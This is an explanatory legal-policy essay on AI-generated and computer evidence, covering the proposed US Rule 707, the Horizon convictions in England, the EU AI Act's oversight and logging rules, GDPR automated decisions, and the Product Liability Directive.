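The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. It believes that Rule 702 already covers AI-generated evidence and that the new rule may never be needed, according to Williams (2026), writing for the law firm Proskauer. Elizabeth Shapiro, the department's representative, told the committee in May that judges could already require an expert under their general power to control how lawyers present evidence.

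The committee's papers partly support her. They cite few cases in which a jury heard an AI conclusion without an expert. Police departments usually treat face matches as leads, so prosecutors often have no reason to mention them at trial. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association also preferred to wait and see what problems appeared.

The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association answered that parties are already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that her colleagues were seeing this. Her account is consistent with the small number of rulings, because most criminal cases end in guilty pleas and a defence lawyer who does not realise that AI produced a result will not object to it.

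If the department is right that Rule 702 already applies, Rule 707 would add few burdens beyond notice. The department's objection is more convincing as a concern about which technologies the rule would cover.

### Which outputs should count

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, warned that the published draft could make it harder to admit location data and surveillance footage, which courts accept routinely. Others said that "machine-generated" could describe almost anything, including emails. Capra replied that the rule would cover only output that amounts to an expert opinion, not routine compilations of data.

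The example given by the rule's drafter shows why they were worried. He described the AirTag case as exactly what can happen when Rule 702's standards do not apply, but an AirTag outputs location data. If he would apply the rule to a tracking device that millions of people own, a cautious lawyer might hire an expert for every phone map.

Roth makes a more useful distinction, which Owens also drew, between conclusions a computer generates and data it merely copies. Police use a program called Cellebrite to extract data from phones. If it copies a suspect's messages, the jury can read them and decide what they mean. But if software then analyses the messages and identifies one man as the suspect's key contact, somebody needs to defend that conclusion.

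Some cases will still be difficult. Sorting messages by date only organises them, while grouping them by subject requires judgements about their meaning. A judge could ask whether the jurors can check the program's result against the original material themselves. They could check a sorted list of 50 messages, but not a ranking based on 200,000.

### An expert every time, or good tests?

Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that campaigns on court rules, wanted a presumption that "machine opinions" are admissible only through an expert. It argues that the other side needs somebody to question. In the pharmacy case, the other side could ask an expert whether the program had been tested on images taken from above, and the expert would have to admit if it had not.

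The main objection to requiring a technical expert is cost, and National Law Review reports fears that the requirement would favour parties with more money. A defendant with software output placing him across town would also need an expert to use it. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI and law, think judges could limit the expense by setting early deadlines for disclosing AI evidence, which would make a full hearing unnecessary in many cases.

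Other commenters would let a party prove reliability with independent tests alone. In an article on AI in the courtroom, the law professor Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney borrow a question from two AI researchers, who ask whether you would rather fly in an experimental aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in one that has no such explanation but has completed 100 flights safely.

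Most people would presumably choose the tested aircraft, but a test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero, especially when the test is small, as it was with the DNA mixtures. A face recognition program that made no false matches in 1,000 comparisons of different people could still have a false match rate of 0.3%, which would produce about 3,000 false matches in a search of a million photographs.

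A program can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito describe one that seemed to recognise pictures of horses but was detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on those pictures. It would have kept passing tests that used the same collection of pictures. Jurs and DeVito would admit AI evidence only if a court can examine how the system works.

An expert might have noticed the tag, and could tell a judge whether the test images resembled the still from the pharmacy, so the redraft's preference for an expert is reasonable. But neither the text nor the note defines "exceptional circumstances" beyond mentioning convincing tests and objective studies, so some judges may treat any favourable study as exceptional.

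### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. If a friend had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally keep the statement out of evidence. Bellin would expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, without changing the rules on expert testimony. Legal Theory Blog reproduces the summary of his article in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

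The idea is attractive mainly because it reverses the default. A party would have to find an exception to the hearsay rule before a lay witness could repeat a program's conclusion. Judges and lawyers are familiar with those exceptions, which Bellin thinks would separate good AI evidence from bad surprisingly well. Experts could still base opinions on AI output if specialists in their field would reasonably do so, as they already can with other hearsay.

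Some hearsay exceptions would transfer to machines more easily than others. The one for remarks made in sudden excitement is based on the idea that a startled person has no time to invent a lie, which is irrelevant to a program. The exception for routine business records could let in too much if a police department ran face searches every day and filed the results. A judge can reject a business record if the way it was prepared suggests that it is untrustworthy, but the objecting party has to show this. Under Rule 707, the party offering a face match would have to prove that it was reliable. The hearsay approach would therefore work better against casual uses of a chatbot than against systems that police use routinely.

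### After the Boston meeting

The committee invited technical experts and lawyers to discuss the redraft in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Changing "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" had evidently not settled what the rule would cover.

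At the same meeting, the committee considered a separate draft rule on deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images made with AI. Members appeared divided, perhaps partly because only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

*Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. The committee has agreed that, if work continues, the redraft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until then, a defence lawyer who wants a face match to be supported by an expert witness will have to persuade the judge that Rule 702 applies, or that the technician's evidence fails even the lower standard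 for authentication.

### England and Wales presume that the computer works

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The presumption comes from older cases about mechanical devices. Judges did not want to hear proof every time that a speedometer or a set of traffic lights had been working, so they required it only if someone gave them a reason for doubt.

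For 16 years, Parliament imposed a stricter rule on computer records in criminal cases. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The party did not always need an expert to show this. In 1993, the UK's highest court let a store detective who was familiar with a shop's tills vouch for their printed records.

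In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought that the requirement had become impractical as computers grew more complex, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament's repeal of the section took effect in April 2000 and left the common-law presumption in place. A 2003 law requires proof that any information a person supplied to the machine was accurate, but not that the software handled it correctly.

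### The Horizon convictions

At about the time of the repeal, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, a new accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, used it to record sales and cash. If a branch held less money than Horizon recorded, the Post Office often demanded the difference and sometimes prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

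In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing about £75,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Nobody had seen her take any money, and figures from the Post Office's Horizon accounting system were the main evidence that any was missing.

Her lawyers needed evidence of a fault in Horizon, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that would have revealed one, including Fujitsu's log of known errors. Her expert could suggest ways the software might have gone wrong, and the prosecution could answer that he had not found an actual fault in her branch's accounts. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer received a report on a bug that affected branch accounts, but the defence did not get it.

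Under the presumption, defendants could challenge the computer only with evidence of a malfunction, but without such evidence they struggled to justify their requests for the records that might contain it. Many pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, so no court examined the software in their cases.

The records came out only through a civil lawsuit by about 550 sub-postmasters. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that its early version had been far from robust. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate problems with Horizon or disclose them, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

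Other failures contributed to these convictions, perhaps more than the presumption did. The Post Office, as prosecutor, did not meet its duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. Misra's jury also heard expert evidence from a Fujitsu engineer, who testified for the prosecution. A barrister advising the Post Office concluded in 2013 that the engineer had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The engineer later told a public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him. Misra's case shows a risk in requiring an expert every time, because an expert who works for the supplier can make a faulty system more convincing.

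A computer can also be reliable in general and wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose, using invented figures, that Horizon created a serious false shortfall in one branch in 1,000 each year. In a network of 12,000 branches, that would be 12 false shortfalls a year. If 24 sub-postmasters a year really stole money, a third of the serious shortfalls would be false, even though the software had made no such error in 99.9% of branches. Prosecutors picked branches where either a person or the software had gone wrong, rather than a random sample. The same problem arises in a search of a large fingerprint database.

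### What could replace the presumption

The presumption was still in place in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. It suggested concentrating on evidence that software generates and leaving out material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. Roth draws a similar distinction, and an English law would need to deal with the same difficult cases.

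The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists had already proposed a solution to the problem of access. A party relying on a computer would first disclose a standard set of documents, including its list of known bugs, its audits and its records of changes to the software. If those gave no reason for concern, the court could presume that the computer was working. Otherwise the party would have to prove that any faults had not affected the evidence. This would cost much less than calling an expert in every case, because any organisation that maintains its software well should already have the documents. The proposal would depend on the organisation handing over all of them, which the Post Office did not do.

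The Horizon cases also show a weakness in the American proposal. Horizon was ordinary accounting software that added up transactions, and its output looked like a routine compilation of data. Capra said the published version of Rule 707 would not cover such compilations, and the redraft covers only AI, so probably neither version would have applied to Horizon.

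## European Union rules on human oversight and liability

The English and American proposals would test software when someone offers its output in court. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly applies earlier, when a company puts a system on the market and when an agency starts using it. The Act calls the company the provider and the agency the deployer, and both have duties if the system is "high-risk". The Act leaves the rules on what evidence a court may hear to each country's law.

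### Which investigative tools are high-risk

A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The law enforcement section, which SpringLex reproduces, includes lie detectors, tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, and tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. It also includes tools that profile people or assess whether they will offend. A separate entry covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for an unknown person's face.

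The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "reliability" as how trustworthy, accurate and credible the evidence is. Tools that only collect, search, translate or arrange information fall outside that entry. The table below includes several examples from the Commission's *Law Enforcement* page.

| Police tool | High-risk? | Reason |
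|---|---|---|
| Face search of recorded video | Yes | It is remote biometric identification |
| Detection of altered video | Yes | It judges whether evidence is authentic |
| Scoring a witness's credibility | Yes | It judges whether a source is reliable |
| Real-time gunshot detection | No | It detects sounds, not people |
| Matching a bullet's markings to a database | No | It searches for similarities |
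| Transcribing an interview | No | It does not judge whether the witness is truthful |

The Act therefore gives fuller coverage to software that evaluates existing evidence than to software that produces new evidence. A gunshot detector responds to sounds, but prosecutors used an alert from one to accuse Michael Williams of murder. The bullet example is also hard to justify, because a false match could implicate the gun's owner.

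The European Commission's examples do not mention DNA mixture software. Its supplier could argue that the software falls outside the law enforcement list because a likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sample supports one hypothesis over another, not whether the sample is reliable. The supplier might also argue that the program is not AI, since the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* note that the Act does not cover all software. Programs that classify accident causes for a safety board probably fall outside the list too, because the board does not investigate crimes.

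The European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the EU AI Act means, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

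### An image sorter and a witness scorer

Some systems on the list escape the high-risk rules because they have little influence on decisions. Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a system if its provider intends it to do one of the following:

- Perform a narrow procedural task.
- Improve the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
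- Perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons before selling the system. A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or reliability.

Suppose police use a program to sort 200,000 photographs from a seized phone into topics such as vehicles, documents and weapons. Under the draft guidelines, this does not count as evaluating their reliability, so the program needs no exemption. If officers were checking whether the photographs were authentic, and the program only grouped them for that check, it would be on the list but exempt as a narrow procedural tool.

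The program would probably lose that exemption if it labelled pictures "useful" or "less useful", because the European Commission regards this as a value judgement. But that limit matters only for uses on the list. A program that ranked ordinary seized photographs by relevance could stay outside the rules, even if detectives missed the only picture supporting an alibi because the program had filed it under "family events".

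A program might compare a witness's statement with phone records and the witness's past statements, then score the statement 35 out of 100 for reliability. The draft guidelines list this kind of tool as high-risk. It can't qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, because it gives a specific evaluation of the case. It probably also profiles the witness, which rules out every exemption.

The provider can't avoid the rules by telling detectives to make the final decision. The Commission states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, and that a provider can't make a system low-risk just by adding a reviewer. The provider also couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the program into a harmless sorter and a separate scorer, since the Commission would assess them together if their joint output influenced the decision.

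A different design might qualify, in which the detective first records an assessment of the statement and a program then points out that the witness gave two different times for the same event. The Commission accepts tools that flag contradictions in finished work, provided they do not replace the result with a materially different one. The design is close to Level 2 on Swofford and Champod's scale, where the expert forms an opinion before seeing the output.

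### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| The overseer must be able to | Example in a police face search |
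|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Knowing that it performs badly on images taken from above |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that a high score can make a face look more similar |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 99% is not a 99% chance of a match |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reporting that none of the candidates is the robber |
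| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halting a search of the wrong database |

The right to disregard or override the output matters most in forensic work. A face search may finish in seconds, so a stop button is little help, and the damage comes from what people do with the result. Article 26 therefore also requires the deployer, such as a police force, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A force like Fargo's, which admitted giving no in-house training on facial recognition, would struggle to show that it had complied.

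The EU AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name, but Article 14 requires only that the system enable overseers to stay aware of it. An officer who knows about the bias can still be influenced by the system's score. Software that hides the score until the officer has recorded an opinion would give better protection, but the Act neither requires nor forbids this.

### Two people for a biometric match

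Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of them may be the person operating the system, and an automatic log of the two checks may be enough.

"Separately" does not clearly mean blind, and the difference can be large. In the first section's burglary example, one careful reviewer kept 95% of true candidates and 10% of false ones, and about 35% of the candidates left were right. If a second reviewer was equally careful and made unrelated errors, the expected numbers left would be

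0.57 × 0.95² ≈ 0.51 true candidates and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 false ones.

About 84% would then be right. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, the figure would stay at 35%, although the log would show two confirmations in both cases. The figure for real reviewers would fall between these two, because they look at the same blurred image.

The two-person rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police, whose mistakes can put an innocent person in jail, while a private company using a similar system would still need two reviewers. The exception is easier to defend in an emergency, such as the search for a kidnapped child, than in a shoplifting case where officers have weeks to compare faces.

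### Searches of recorded footage

Article 26(10) sets separate rules for searches of recorded material, which the Act calls "post" remote biometric identification. If police are searching for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, they need authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

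Police do not need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption probably covers a search like the one that led to Robert Williams. The authorisation rule would apply more clearly if police searched a city's recordings to find where a suspect they had already identified had been.

Other protections apply in both situations. Police may not search without a link to a crime, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a missing person. They must document each use in the police file and report their use of the technology annually. They may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect, such as an arrest, based solely on the system's output.

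The word "solely" causes the same difficulty here as in New York's policy, because a tainted lineup could count as the second piece of evidence. Article 26(10) contains no equivalent of Detroit's rule on lineups, but member states may pass stricter laws and could add one.

### What the logs contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

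The minimum log would have helped Kimberlee Williams's lawyers, because police in three counties did not know who had run the search behind her arrest. But it does not include the candidate list, the scores or the reviewers' reasons. A defence lawyer could learn from it that two officers had confirmed a match, but not whether either had hesitated.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for a criminal case. In the Caneiro case, the dispute over STRmix alone took three years. A police force could avoid losing the log during a case by keeping it with the case file and deleting both at the same time.

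### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027, according to *Article 113 entry into force and application*, and to AI in regulated products from August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

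Until then, police have no duty under the Act to follow the rules on oversight, logging or searches of recorded footage. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation, lists a later final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. The date comes from a transitional rule for systems already in service, so a police force that bought its face search program early could have until 2030 to comply.

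Most of the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Among other practices, they forbid building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. They also forbid police to identify people in public places in real time, with narrow exceptions.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

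In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on this right in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting whether she would repay it. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency explained the method in general terms but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

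The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

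The judgment matters for nominal review because the court considered how people use a score, not who signs the final document. A laboratory examiner who approves 98% of a program's matches does not necessarily draw strongly on the program, because nearly all of its matches may be right. The laboratory could test her with false pairs, showing some with a high score and others with no score. If she approved 90% of the false pairs with a high score and 10% of those with no score, her decisions would largely depend on the score.

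The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so courts must decide case by case. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. The New Jersey court reached a similar compromise over TrueAllele's code. White & Case reports that the EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR, so these rules may change.

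### Police data have their own directive

Directive 2016/680, rather than the GDPR, covers police and prosecutors when they process personal data to investigate crime. Because it is a directive, each country implements it through its own legislation, so details vary.

| | GDPR | Police directive |
|---|---|---|
| Which automated decisions it restricts | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Those with adverse legal effects or significant effects |
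| When they are allowed | For some contracts, with explicit consent, or if a law authorises them | Only if a law authorises them |
| Minimum safeguard in the text | Usually human intervention and a chance to respond and contest the decision | Human intervention |
| Right to learn the logic involved | Yes | Not in the list of information a person can request |

The directive is stricter in one respect, since police can't rely on a suspect's consent. But a suspect can find out less, and police can restrict access to data to avoid obstructing an investigation. The suspect may therefore have trouble showing that a score decided the case.

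The Court's reasoning in SCHUFA could probably extend to the directive, whose wording on automated decisions is similar. If detectives arrested nearly everyone whose face the software matched, a court could treat the match as the decision. It would have less reason to do so if the software produced a long list of candidates whom detectives usually rejected. The judgment interpreted only the GDPR, so a court would still have to rule on whether the same reasoning applies to the directive.

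The directive also requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a possible match became an "identified" suspect as it passed between investigators. A file that kept the software's result, the reviewer's opinion and the confirmed facts under separate headings would make that mistake harder.

### Could a wrongly arrested person sue the software maker?

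The AI Act lets regulators punish companies but creates no general right to damages, and any fines do not go to the person arrested. *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (Afroze, 2026) reports that breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

A person harmed by faulty software can instead claim under the Product Liability Directive of 2024. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the maker was careless.

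The directive also helps claimants who can't inspect the software. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

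The directive covers only claims for compensation, so it would not have applied to Seema Misra's criminal trial. Such rules could have helped her, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

The main obstacle for someone wrongly arrested is that the directive covers only certain kinds of damage. It allows claims for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. It does not cover loss of liberty, or lost wages or humiliation on their own. A man held for 30 hours who then lost his job would have no claim under the directive. If he developed post-traumatic stress disorder, he could claim for that harm and the wages he lost because of it.

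He would still have to show that the software was defective. If the program merely returned a lookalike, that would be as hard as in an American product liability claim. His case would be stronger if the program displayed the wrong person's name beside a photograph, or made far more errors than its maker had declared. A breach of the AI Act might also help him, because a court must presume a defect if a product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage he suffered. It is unsettled how far this presumption covers breaches of the rules on human oversight.

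If a defect in the software and a third party's mistake, such as a detective's carelessness, together caused the damage, the software's maker remains fully liable to the injured person. A contract between the maker and the police, like the one Clearview AI had in Louisiana, cannot limit that person's rights under the directive. The maker could still argue that the detective's failure to check, and not the software, caused the harm.

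The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing under national fault rules by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Because national law can cover more kinds of damage, the directive might have helped a claimant who had lost only his liberty. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

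A wrongly arrested person in the EU will therefore usually do better to sue the authorities, as most claimants in the United States do.

| Claim | Against whom | Main thing to prove | Is lost liberty enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | The software maker | A defect that caused listed damage | No |
| Police data directive | The police or another responsible authority | Unlawful data processing that caused damage | Possibly, as non-material damage |
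| European Convention on Human Rights | The state | An arrest that violated the right to liberty | Yes |

Police may lawfully arrest an innocent person if they reasonably suspect him, so to succeed in the claim under the Convention, he has to show that the face match and any other evidence did not justify suspicion.

### Possible oversight and effective oversight

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 fails to address known problems with human supervision. People who trust an accurate system are less likely to notice when it fails, so supervision becomes harder as the system improves. The post accepts that a law covering many industries has to be vague, but objects that research has identified serious problems with oversight and no clear solutions.

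Article 14 does acknowledge automation bias, so part of this criticism goes too far, but the rest is largely right. Providers must declare how accurate their systems are, but Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that reviewers must catch. Even if a provider supplied a clear manual, an override button and a warning about automation bias, reviewers could still approve 90% of false matches.

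A regulator has some room to demand more, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". The regulator could ask a provider to test typical users with known false matches and publish how many the users caught. Such a test would cost money, and results from one police force might not apply to another with less training. But without it, the regulator would have to judge the controls by their design, with no evidence that they work.

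Afroze defends the Act by comparing it with American practice. Under Rule 702, a court examines a tool only if someone challenges it in a particular case, and often without the technical records it needs. The Act requires documentation, bias checks and logs before anyone is accused, and monitoring after the sale. She considers this more coherent than leaving generalist judges to reach different answers about similar software. She also criticises a Virginia case in which a court treated a face match as a lead that a detective had confirmed, although seeing the match had probably influenced the detective's opinion.

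Her comparison is persuasive about timing, because the Act's duties would apply to the search that led to a defendant's arrest, even if he pleads guilty and never reaches a Rule 702 hearing. It is less persuasive about which tools the Act covers, since she includes gunshot detection among those that need better rules and the Commission's draft leaves it off the high-risk list. Her paper also predates the postponement to December 2027, which leaves only the American rules in force for now.

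Afroze would combine the two approaches. A named expert would sign a statement for each piece of AI evidence, confirming that the system was suitable and that they had independently assessed the result and accepted responsibility for it. This would give the defence someone to question, which the Act does not. But like the signature on a California police report, the statement would not prove how carefully the expert had checked the result.

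She also proposes that American courts presume a system reliable if it has passed the EU's conformity assessment, unless the other side shows that it performs differently in practice. Providers carry out this assessment themselves for most systems on the Annex III list, including tools that score witnesses. An American judge who applied the presumption to such a tool would therefore be relying on the provider's assessment of its own product.
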